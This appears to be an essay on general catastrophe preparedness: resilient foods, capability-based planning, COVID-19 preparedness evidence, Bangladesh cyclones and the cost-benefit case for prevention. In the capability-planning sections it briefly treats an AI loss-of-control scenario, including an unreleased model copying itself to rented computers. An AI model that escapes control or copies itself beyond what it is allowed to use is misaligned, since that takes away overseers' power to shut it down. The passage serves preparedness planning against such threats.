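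Wildavsky chooses between anticipation and resilience based on whether people can predict the danger and whether they know what to do about it. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when both predictability and knowledge are high. An asteroid on a known orbit would meet both conditions if engineers had a proven way to deflect it. When only one condition holds, he wants more resilience and less anticipation. Geologists know which cities face large earthquakes, for example, but nobody can stop one. When neither holds, he relies on resilience.

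Besides the difficulty of prediction, he gives another reason: safety and harm come from the same things, so banning something dangerous may also remove a source of safety. He also argues for a "rule of sacrifice", that a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts can take risks and sometimes fail. For example, firms in a market go bankrupt, and others in the economy learn from their mistakes.

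Short thinks Wildavsky takes this too far. Scientists and governments discovered many hazards only because they looked for them, and this monitoring is partly why people now live longer. Backups also work only when their failures are independent, and in large, tightly connected systems one fault can disable several at once.

A more basic problem for existential risk is that trial and error works only if someone survives the error, and the rule of sacrifice protects the whole by risking the parts, but an existential catastrophe destroys the whole. Resilience can therefore be a poor strategy even against an unpredictable danger, if people would have no second attempt. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* reaches a similar view by comparing conventional risk management with resilience planning in three cases. Both approaches seem effective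 for Venice during the Black Death. For artificial intelligence and extraterrestrials, the paper suggests that lowering the probability of the threat may do more good than increasing resilience to it.

Wildavsky's argument also doesn't fit a government programme well. He recommends preparing for dangers that nobody has predicted, as general preparedness does, but a central authority would have to plan that preparedness in advance. He expected resilience to come from decentralised experiment and wealth. His reasoning supports spare manufacturing capacity and many independent laboratories more directly than it supports a national warehouse.

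### Planning for a lost function

In *The All Needs Approach to Emergency Response*, Donahue, Cunnion and colleagues (2012) propose organising planning around people's needs. They argue that both all-hazards and scenario-specific planning have fallen short in practice and left communities dissatisfied, because planners neglected the needs those communities perceived.

A formula from Liu and colleagues helps to explain why this could work for much larger catastrophes:

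Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent to which the two come into contact. A waterworks that runs only on mains electricity, for example, has the same vulnerability to a solar storm, a cyberattack and a war. A backup generator would remove that vulnerability, but it wouldn't help if the river were poisoned, because the city would then have lost its source of clean water rather than its electricity.

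Two losses could threaten the food supply of the whole world: the loss of sunlight for crops, and the loss of electricity and industry.

A nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could each dim sunlight for years. Soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. An eruption would put sulphur there, where it forms a reflective haze, and an asteroid impact would throw up dust and soot. After Tambora erupted in 1815, the haze ruined harvests in Europe and New England the following summer. It thinned within a few years, but soot from a nuclear war could linger for about a decade.

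Lili Xia and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022) used climate and crop models to estimate how far the soot from a nuclear war would reduce food production. In their smallest scenario, a limited war between India and Pakistan, global calorie production would fall by about 7% within five years. After a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, it would fall by about 90% in the third or fourth year. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have disputed how much soot would rise high enough to have this effect, so the losses could be much smaller. Either way, the remedy has to be food that needs less light or warmth.

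| Resilient food | How it works | What limits its speed | Would it work without electricity and industry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocated crops | Farmers plant cold-tolerant crops such as potatoes and wheat in the tropics, which stay warmer than elsewhere | Seed supplies, and then one growing season | Yes, but with lower yields |
| Greenhouse crops | Plastic film on simple frames traps warmth over tropical fields | The supply of film, so large areas would probably take a year or more | Only while existing film lasts |
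| Seaweed | Farms grow it on ropes in tropical seas | The time needed to make ropes and build farms | On a small scale, because boats and rope factories need fuel and power |
| Sugar from wood | Mills separate cellulose from wood, and acid or enzymes break it down into sugar | Months to convert an existing paper mill, and longer to build a new plant | No |

*Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (Jehn et al., 2024) gives one of the more detailed estimates. It simulated seaweed growth in a nuclear winter and found that farms could expand to produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's human food demand in around nine to fourteen months. Seaweed contains too much iodine to be a staple, so people would eat only part of this, and the rest would feed animals or become fuel. The simulated seaweed grew better after a larger war, because colder surface water mixes more with the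 nutrient-rich water below. Nobody has ever built seaweed farms nearly as fast as in the simulation.

Because of the delay, stored food matters even to a plan that depends on new food. If stocks lasted six months after harvests failed, and seaweed took nine to fourteen months to reach that scale, people would have to make the stocks last three to eight months longer. Rationing would help, and so would slaughtering livestock early, since animals eat about a third of the world's grain.

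Losing electricity and industry is a different problem from losing sunlight. A severe solar storm, a nuclear explosion at high altitude or a very large cyberattack could cause it, and so could a pandemic that kept power station staff at home. Sunlight would be normal, but farmers would run short of fertiliser, fuel and power for irrigation. They would need hand tools, draught animals, and crops such as beans that add nitrogen to the soil. A grain reserve would help after either loss, but a paper mill converted to make food would be useless without power. A nuclear war could take away both sunlight and industry, so a plan for nuclear war that assumes working factories might fail.

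### Capability-based planning

Planners still have to decide what to buy and whom to train. Capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security, works towards that decision from a set of scenarios:

1. Planners write scenarios that differ from one another, such as a pandemic, a hurricane and a long power cut.
2. They list the tasks that someone would have to carry out in each one. A task on all three lists might be supplying a city with drinking water.
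3. They turn these tasks into capabilities, stated as an action and its object, with a measurable target. For example, the government can deliver drinking water to a million people within 48 hours.
4. They compare the target with what the government can do now. If its tankers can supply only 400,000 people, the gap is 600,000.
5. They choose which gaps to close, because no budget is large enough for all of them.

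The last step needs an explicit rule, and Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe several in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring. A stricter rule counts a capability only where it changes the outcome of the crisis, and an insurance rule counts only protection against the worst cases. The choice of rule matters for general preparedness. For example, a coordination centre would be somewhat useful in almost every scenario but decisive in few, so it does much better under the no-regret rule. The team's small pilot on AI scenarios shows the same pattern.

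The result also depends on who writes the scenarios. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security derived its 2007 Target Capabilities List from 15 National Planning Scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards attacks. Suppose one capability helps only against terrorism and another only in natural disasters and accidents. The first helps in 80% of the scenarios and the second in 20%. If only five of the 15 concerned terrorism, the figures would be 33% and 67%. Planners would then buy different things, even though the capabilities would be as useful as before. The scenarios also stayed fixed from the mid-2000s while the threats changed.

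To make such choices visible, Mengesha and colleagues pick three yes-or-no features for each type of threat, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. This forces planners to consider cases they might otherwise skip, but someone still has to choose the features, and a different team would get different scenarios. Counting every scenario equally isn't neutral either, because a capability that helps in ten regional disasters would outrank one that helps in a single catastrophe capable of ending civilisation. A planner who cares mainly about existential risk would have to give that catastrophe far more weight, which means estimating how likely it is, and the method's supporters hoped to avoid such estimates.

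### What transfers between catastrophes

Critics of general preparedness object that different catastrophes have more in common at some stages than at others. Prevention is mostly specific to the hazard, because a virus laboratory, a missile command and an AI developer fail in different ways and need different safeguards. Recovery is more general, because survivors' basic needs are much the same after any catastrophe. Response falls in between. Officials need radios and a chain of command in any crisis, but they isolate people to contain an epidemic and disconnect lines to contain a grid failure.

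The objection is broadly right, so general preparedness helps least against dangers that people must prevent because they couldn't recover from them.

The table applies this to four catastrophes. The AI column covers a scenario in which an AI system is operating outside anyone's control and doing visible damage, but people can still act against it.

| Capacity | Pandemic | Nuclear war | Grid failure | AI loss of control |
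|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty desk for warnings | Partly: laboratories must identify the disease | Partly: military sensors give the first warning, perhaps only minutes ahead | Partly: the failure is obvious, but its cause may not be | Partly: staff need AI specialists to interpret reports |
| Named lead with emergency powers | Yes | Partly: the lead may be dead, so successors need the same powers | Yes | Partly: the powers must cover data centres and AI developers |
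| Backup radio | Partly: ordinary networks usually still work | Partly: equipment must survive blast and electrical pulses | Yes | Partly: the system might interfere with it or imitate officials |
| Generators and fuel at waterworks | Partly: useful if staff absences cause power cuts | Partly: useful outside the areas hit | Yes, until the fuel runs out | Partly: useful unless the system attacks them too |
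| Food reserves | Yes: they cover broken supply chains | Partly: they last months, but darkness may last years | Yes | Partly: they keep people alive but do not restore control |
| Resilient foods for low sunlight | No: sunlight is normal | Yes, if enough industry survives | Mostly no: sunlight is normal, and several of these foods need industry | No, unless the system causes a war or something similar |
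| Trained reserves | Yes, with protective equipment | Partly: fallout restricts movement | Yes | Partly: they can run some services by hand |
| Means of shutting down AI computing | No | No | No, unless an AI system caused the failure | Yes, if people act early enough |

Grid failure has the most unconditional entries, probably because it most resembles the disasters people designed these capacities for. Nuclear war and AI loss of control have few. Nuclear war destroys the equipment and kills the people that a plan relies on, while an AI system could adapt to whatever its opponents do. The only "yes" in the AI column is for a hazard-specific measure, and it depends on acting early.

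Many of the "partly" entries describe general capacity that needs a specialised addition. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself to rented computers. Officials would need to know who would detect it, which agency was responsible and what legal powers could stop it, including access to computing providers and orders to shut systems down. A government with a practised crisis centre could add those powers and a list of specialists to its existing plans more easily than it could set up a separate organisation. Without the powers, officials might coordinate well but have no legal way to turn the computers off.

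## Did preparation help when disasters came?

COVID-19 was the largest recent test of disaster preparedness. Shortly before it began, in October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, and its partners published the Global Health Security Index, which used public documents to score the readiness of 195 countries from 0 to 100. The United States came first. The index covered six categories: preventing dangerous outbreaks, detecting them, responding rapidly, treating patients, keeping international commitments, and the "risk environment", which includes conditions such as effective government, public confidence in it, inequality and the quality of infrastructure.

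Most of the index concerns infectious disease, but some of it measures general preparedness, such as emergency planning, exercises and communications. If preparation saves lives, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths, and the correlation between the two, which can range from −1 to +1, should be negative. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider and colleagues (2020) found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between scores and deaths per million by July 2020. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom for longer. The correlation there was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

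### Preparedness scores and trust

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study in the *Lancet*, compared 177 countries and territories more carefully, covering the pandemic up to September 2021. It used estimates that correct for unreported deaths, and it separated the share of people who caught the virus from the share of infected people who died.

They adjusted both figures for conditions that governments can't change quickly. For infections, these included the season, altitude, population density and national income. For deaths among the infected, they included age, income, body weight, smoking and air pollution. The team then tested whether the adjusted figures were linked to 12 measures of pandemic preparedness, seven of health-care capacity, and ten of social and political conditions. Because testing so many measures would produce some links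 by chance, they set a stricter threshold than usual for statistical significance.

Neither health-care capacity nor any of the preparedness measures had a meaningful link with either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but kept both adjusted rates low.

Trust had a much stronger link with infections. Differences in how many people said that "most people can be trusted" accounted for 16.5% of the variation between countries, and differences in trust in government accounted for 7.4%. If trust does reduce infections, Bollyky and colleagues estimated that raising every less trusting country to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented 40% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%. People who trust their neighbours may be more willing to wear masks or stay at home because they expect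 others to do the same. Trust had no significant link with the share of infected people who died.

These are large effects, but a comparison between countries can't show that trust caused them. Low trust tends to go with inequality and corruption, either of which might help the virus spread in other ways. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. The infection estimates are also rough for countries with poor records. Afghanistan's estimate, for example, was 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a range from 507 to 1,111.

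### Why later studies reached different results

COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and countries with high scores tend to be rich and have older populations. They also tend to count their dead more completely. Both facts can make a well-prepared country look worse than it was. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, addressed these problems in a study of 183 countries. They counted excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and calculated a ratio for each country:

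Comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate

Suppose two countries of the same size each have 2,000 excess deaths, but one has an older population. At American rates for each age group, the older country would have had 4,000 excess deaths and the younger one 1,000. The ratios of actual to expected deaths are therefore 0.5 and 2, so the older country did four times as well by this measure, although both have the same crude excess death rate.

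Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. After the adjustment, it was −0.39. After also controlling for income, a score five points higher was associated with an age-adjusted excess death ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

Age explains much of the difference from the earliest studies, but not the disagreement with the *Lancet* study, which also adjusted for age. The two teams may have reached different results because they measured different outcomes. Excess deaths include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full, and the *Lancet* team's two rates capture these deaths less directly. The *Lancet* team also adjusted for more conditions. Adjusting for smoking and obesity removes part of the benefit of preparedness if a good health service reduces them, but leaving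 them out could overstate that benefit if they vary for unrelated reasons.

The result also depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they instead used figures from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared. For countries scoring below 40, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times as high as the World Health Organization's. Many of these countries lack reliable death records, so all three sets of figures rely on statistical models.

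Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models depend too heavily on reported deaths, and two studies give this some support. One study in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that better-prepared countries had more complete data. But the main result depends on the countries with the worst records, which is a concern. Three of the eight people who wrote the 2023 study also worked at NTI, which helps produce the index.

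Preparedness is also hard to separate from wealth. *The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, cites a 2024 critique in which several members of the *Lancet* team argued that tests of preparedness must account properly for national income. Boyd, Baker and Wilson used scores from before the pandemic, adjusted for income and corruption, and separated islands from other places. They would expect a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people to have about 27 fewer if its score were ten points higher. Among islands, scores had no meaningful link with deaths. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because they could close their borders more effectively.

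Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found weaker support for the index in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. They studied only 59 countries, all with complete monthly death records, which avoids much of the dispute over missing data. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. This suggests that much of the apparent benefit came from being a rich country with strong institutions. It doesn't show that preparedness was useless, because splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a moderate effect hard to detect.

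### Which kinds of preparation mattered?

The overall score combines very different things, so its parts are more useful. This table gives some results from Ledesma and colleagues. The more negative the correlation, the more strongly higher scores on that measure were associated with fewer age-adjusted excess deaths.

| Part of the index | Correlation with deaths | Still linked after allowing for income? |
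|---|---|---|
| Risk environment, whole category | −0.59 | Yes |
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | Yes |
| Access to communications infrastructure | −0.40 | Yes |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 | Yes |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 | Barely |
| Case-based investigation | −0.18 | Yes |
| Laboratory strength and quality | −0.14 | No |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | No |
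| Emergency response operation | −0.03 | No |

The strongest links are with the general condition of a country, and the links with emergency managers' main activities are much weaker. The risk environment was also the only category linked with deaths under all three sets of mortality estimates. Bollyky and colleagues found no such link with infections or with deaths among the infected, so even this result isn't settled. If it is right, it is a stronger argument for improving government in general than for general preparedness.

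The weak results for exercises and operations may partly reflect how NTI and its partners compiled the index. They relied on public documents, which can show that a government has a plan but not whether its staff could carry it out. The United States, for example, had the highest score, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had lower mortality ratios. Ledesma and colleagues attribute the US result to different strategies in different states, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public.

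### The British influenza plan

In 2019, people in Britain and abroad widely believed that the United Kingdom, too, was among the best-prepared countries in the world, according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett 2024), the first report of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that the country was badly prepared for any catastrophic emergency, including the Covid-19 pandemic. Her team took evidence from 68 witnesses and used more than 18,000 documents.

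The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. Officials thought they could adapt it to other diseases, but they virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. Influenza usually passes from one person to the next within a few days, which leaves little time to find and isolate a patient's contacts. Contact tracing is therefore less useful in a plan for influenza than in one for a slower disease. Hallett found that the government's strategy gave too little weight to preventing the disease from spreading and to how measures against it would affect the economy and society.

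Officials had opportunities to notice these gaps. In 2016, for example, they rehearsed an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, another coronavirus disease. Hallett concluded that governments hadn't learned enough from such exercises or from earlier outbreaks. She called the emergency planning system labyrinthine because so many organisations shared responsibility for it. Ministers often had no training in emergencies, heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion, and didn't challenge it enough. Hospitals and social care were close to capacity before the pandemic.

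Her recommendations are mostly about "whole-system" emergencies, meaning those that affect so many parts of national life that no single department can manage them. She wants each of the UK's governments to have one ministerial committee for preparedness, chaired by its leader or deputy leader, and one group of senior officials to carry out its policy. She would also end the practice of making a single department responsible for preparing for such an emergency, hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and create an independent body to advise on preparedness. (How far the government has acted on this belongs with the question of whether governments keep up their preparations.)

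Supporters of general preparedness can cite most of this list as evidence. A clear chain of responsibility and better advice would have helped whatever the disease, and would help just as much in a long power cut. The emphasis on influenza also shows the danger of preparing in detail for one scenario and assuming the plan will work for others.

However, one of the most damaging gaps was specific to infectious disease. Britain had no system that it could quickly expand to test large numbers of people, trace their contacts and isolate those infected. A well-run committee could have ordered such a system sooner, but the system would still have needed laboratories, chemicals, trained tracers and a way to reach people at home. It is more general than a vaccine, because it can be adapted to many infectious diseases, but it would not help in a grid failure. Britain therefore needed broader preparation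 for infectious disease as well as better general management.

Some places with low death rates had prepared for a similar disease. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five places that openly tried to keep the COVID-19 virus out or eliminate it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Their average excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 was −2.1 per 100,000, meaning that slightly fewer people died than expected. Elsewhere it was 166.5. Taiwan had built up its public health system before COVID-19. Singapore had learned from the 2003 outbreak of SARS, also a coronavirus disease, though it still struggled to control COVID-19 in crowded dormitories for foreign workers. But the group is small and four of the five are islands, so geography probably explains part of the difference in mortality.

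Inquiries are good at tracing how a particular failure happened, but they are weaker evidence of how many lives better planning would have saved, because their members already know which disease came and which gaps mattered. Hallett claims only that better preparation might have avoided some of the human harm and financial cost.

### Floods, storms and earthquakes

Natural hazards are easier to study because they happen more often. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) gives some of the most widely quoted figures on the value of reducing damage in advance. The institute, an American non-profit, compared the costs and benefits of this work for floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and wildfires.

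| Measure | Benefit for each $1 spent |
|---|---|
| Adopting up-to-date building codes | $11 |
| Federal grants for reducing disaster damage | $6 |
| Building to a higher standard than the code | $4 |
| Strengthening existing buildings | $4 |
| Strengthening utilities and transport | $4 |

These are modelled results. Analysts estimate how often a hazard will strike and how much damage it would do with and without the measure, which gives the average loss avoided each year. They add up these savings over the life of the building, discounting later ones, and divide the total by the cost of the measure.

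Suppose that raising a house costs $10,000 and prevents $100,000 of damage in a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected saving is $1,000 a year. Over 75 years, with a discount rate of 2%, this is worth about $38,700 today, so the ratio of benefits to costs is 3.9 to 1. The ratio would be 3.1 to 1 over 50 years at the same discount rate, and only 1.4 to 1 over 75 years at a rate of 7%.

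The institute's choices on both points favoured higher ratios. According to EESI, an environmental policy institute in Washington, the institute assumed in the 2018 edition that buildings last 75 years instead of 50, which it considered more realistic. For the federal grants, which cover 23 years of spending, the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019) used a discount rate based on the cost of borrowing, which is usually low. The sponsors of earlier editions included the International Code Council, which writes model building codes and so had an interest in the result. Even so, a ratio of 6 to 1 could be much too high and the programme would still pay for itself.

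The figures offer limited support for general preparedness because they cover stronger buildings, roads and power lines, and much of that work protects against only one hazard. Bracing a house against earthquakes, for example, doesn't keep out a flood. The figures don't measure the benefit of each dollar a government spends on a crisis centre, a reserve of volunteers or a month's supply of food.

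### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh provides better evidence about warning and evacuation. A cyclone in November 1970 killed about 300,000 people there, most likely more than any other tropical storm on record. In 1972 the government and the Red Crescent founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which warns coastal communities and organises rescue, first aid and relief. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* describes how warnings now reach people through flags, sirens, loudspeakers, mosques and mobile phones. The government also built raised shelters near the coast.

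Cyclone deaths in Bangladesh eventually fell sharply. According to *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh*, Cyclone Sidr killed 3,500 people in 2007 and Cyclone Amphan killed about 20 in 2020. Sidr's toll was almost 99% lower than the toll in 1970, although far more people lived in Bangladesh by then.

But progress was not steady. A cyclone in 1991, 19 years after the warning programme began, killed about 139,000 people, including more than 20,000 of the 110,000 people on the island of Kutubdia. The programme was overwhelmed by a stronger storm than the one in 1970. *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people* classes the 1991 cyclone as Category 5, the strongest kind, whereas the 1970 storm was Category 3.

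Storms also differ in where they land and how high the tide is, so we can't credit the whole decline to preparation. Amphan, for example, came ashore mainly in India. Forecasts, roads and houses also improved over the same period. But Cyclone Nargis killed well over 100,000 people in neighbouring Myanmar less than six months after Sidr, so milder weather across the region doesn't fully explain the fall in deaths.

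Preparation also had to fit how people lived. *Lived-Experience of Women’s Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh* credits shelters and awareness campaigns with reducing deaths, but explains that many women left home late because custom required them to stay indoors, keep away from men outside the family, and look after children and elderly relatives.

### Catastrophes far outside experience

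The evidence so far comes from disasters much smaller than the ones that matter most for existential risk. COVID-19 caused about 27 million excess deaths by June 2024, or roughly 0.3% of the world's population, and farms, power stations and governments mostly kept working. Beckstead's level 1 events would kill hundreds of millions, and nobody has tested a modern preparedness programme in a disaster close to that size.

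Averages from ordinary disasters can also mislead when a few extreme events do most of the harm. This matters for existential risk, where nearly all that counts is how well preparation works in the worst cases. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones*, a review of storms since 1980, found that fewer than 2% of them killed more than 1,000 people. Two storms, the 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh and Nargis in Myanmar, caused over two-thirds of all cyclone deaths between 1980 and 2009. A programme that worked in 98 storms out of 100 could still have made little difference to total deaths if it failed in the two deadliest.

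Researchers also mostly study preparation in places that get to practise it. *Assessing Risks from Cyclones for Human Lives and Livelihoods* counts 70 cyclones in Bangladesh since 1797, or about one every three years. After each storm, officials can see which warnings failed, and residents are reminded why they should leave. The British influenza strategy, by contrast, failed in the first real pandemic that wasn't influenza. Plans for a nuclear winter or a collapse of the world's power grids have the same problem, because nobody can first correct them through a series of smaller disasters. Exercises are the obvious substitute, but the British government held them and learned too little.

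The historical record has gaps that could make preparation look either better or worse than it is. It contains no catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it, and this could make people too confident that humanity can cope. But successful preparation can also leave little trace. If health workers stop an outbreak after ten cases, it never enters a study of pandemics.

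COVID-19 also showed, in a mild form, what happens when no unaffected region can send help. Governments competed for protective equipment and vaccines because they all needed them at once. Countries in the European Union took patients from neighbours whose hospitals were full, but only while they had spare beds themselves. Taiwan manufactured its own masks, and preparing for a worldwide catastrophe would require more of such self-sufficiency than preparing for a regional one, which makes it more expensive.

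For these reasons, applying the American benefit-cost ratios to global catastrophes would be a mistake. The ratio in the flood example depends on knowing that a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year. Estimates for an unprecedented catastrophe might range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, which would change the ratio a hundredfold. The ratio would also depend on whether the measure still worked after its staff had died or its suppliers had stopped trading.

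Some causal lessons probably carry over to larger catastrophes, because they don't depend on how often a disaster happens. People need to receive a warning, believe it and be able to act on it. Officials need to notice when a plan doesn't fit and have the equipment to try something else. But we can't tell from the evidence on COVID-19 and cyclones whether these things would be enough in a larger catastrophe.

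## Can governments build general preparedness and keep it up?

A grain reserve or a warning system costs money every year, including the many years when nobody needs it. Bangladesh has cyclones often enough that people remember what the money is for, but catastrophes that could end civilisation are far rarer. A government that prepares for one will probably leave office before anybody can tell whether it spent the money well.

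### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined whether American voters encourage spending on preparedness. It used county-level records of natural disasters, federal spending and presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. It compared how relief spending, which comes after a disaster, and preparedness spending, which comes before, affected the vote for the president's party.

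Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Econlib, an economics site, describes graphs from an earlier draft by Healy in which the party's vote share climbs steeply as relief spending rises. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, but they conclude that the government spends too little on it because voters reward relief instead.

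The $15 figure is well above the National Institute of Building Sciences' modelled estimate of $6 for federal grants. Healy and Malhotra worked from records of actual spending and damage, but officials don't distribute money at random, so counties that received more may have differed in other ways. Both estimates come from ordinary disasters. The political incentive to prepare for a nuclear winter is probably even weaker, because no voter has lived through one.

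Success can also reduce support for preparedness. If officials prepare well and a disaster does little harm, people may conclude that the danger was never serious, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Few systems failed on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the effort had been an overreaction. Some of the work may have been unnecessary, since countries that did much less also had few serious failures. But nobody could observe what would have happened without the repairs, so the low number of failures couldn't show how much of the work was needed.

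Spending therefore tends to rise after a crisis and fall as memories fade. In 2006, when avian influenza was in the news, California began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, 50 million respirator masks and 2,400 ventilators. In 2011, short of money, it stopped paying for their upkeep, which saved about $5.8 million a year, under 3% of the purchase price. The *Los Angeles Times* and the news organisation Reveal reported in 2020 that the masks had since expired and the state had given the ventilators away. When COVID-19 arrived, federal officials had likewise not replaced most of the roughly 85 million masks that the federal stockpile had supplied during the influenza pandemic of 2009.

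### Is preparedness worth the money to people alive today?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending far more on prevention without accepting arguments for reducing existential risk that rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules.

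The test relies on the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million is roughly the bottom of the range it used.

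Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, which is stricter than the definition used so far. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk of at least one. If the risk is the same in every decade, the risk for the next decade is about 1.85%.

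They then propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given American dies in a global catastrophe | 5 billion ÷ 9 billion | At least 5/9 |
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 | About 0.055 percentage points |
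| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million each | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes in ten years and the discount rate is 7% | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation ignores everyone outside the United States. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a fall of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

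The reduction in risk is the least certain number. Shulman and Thornley claim that their measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of the possible worlds that match the available evidence about ours. They call this a low bar but don't have space to defend it in full. On their conservative assumptions, the $400 billion programme would fail the test if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

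A bigger difficulty for general preparedness is that most of the measures Shulman and Thornley propose are specific to one hazard. These include vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, treaties on nuclear weapons and research on AI safety. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion, more than nine-tenths of it for biological risks. The largest project is a network that would search waterways and sewage for new diseases. Their result therefore doesn't show that food reserves or backup radios are worth the money.

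We can apply the same method to such a programme, supposing that it cost $100 billion and had no effect on the chance of a catastrophe but saved some of the people who would otherwise die in one. If we leave out AI, because stored food may save nobody from a hostile AI system, Ord's figures give a risk of about 0.8% over the decade. On the conservative assumptions above, the programme would pass if it saved about 2% of the Americans who would otherwise have died. That seems achievable for famine after a nuclear war and less certain for an engineered pandemic. But this test is based on lives saved, so the programme could pass it while hardly changing the risk of extinction.

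Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put overwhelming weight on future generations. The two policies would differ mainly on measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges. They suggest that governments should fund these measures only as much as citizens are willing to pay for them.

They consider their policy politically realistic because it would benefit current voters and because agencies already use cost-benefit analysis. But American agencies mostly apply this method to regulations, while Congress decides how much to spend and can ignore such analysis. Healy and Malhotra had already found that voters failed to reward a kind of spending with a return of about 15 to 1, so a favourable ratio doesn't ensure that voters will reward a policy.

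Countries also have a reason to leave the cost to one another. If one country pays to detect new diseases early, every other country benefits. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to the United States would be $646 billion, which is too little to justify paying for the measure alone. The measure would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost, but each would still prefer the others to pay.

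This problem is less serious for stocks and generators, which mainly protect the country that owns them. A government can justify a grain reserve as protection for its own citizens. However, much of the value for reducing existential risk would come from a country that kept its industry running and could help the rest of the world recover. Governments are unlikely to count that benefit when they set budgets, so even one that prepared sensibly for its own country would probably prepare less than would be best for humanity.

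### Paying for preparedness through its other benefits

In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) accepts that the distant future matters enormously but doubts that most people will act on that. He cites a study in which people discounted lives saved 100 years later at 8% a year. At that rate, saving one life today is worth as much as saving about 2,200 lives a century from now.

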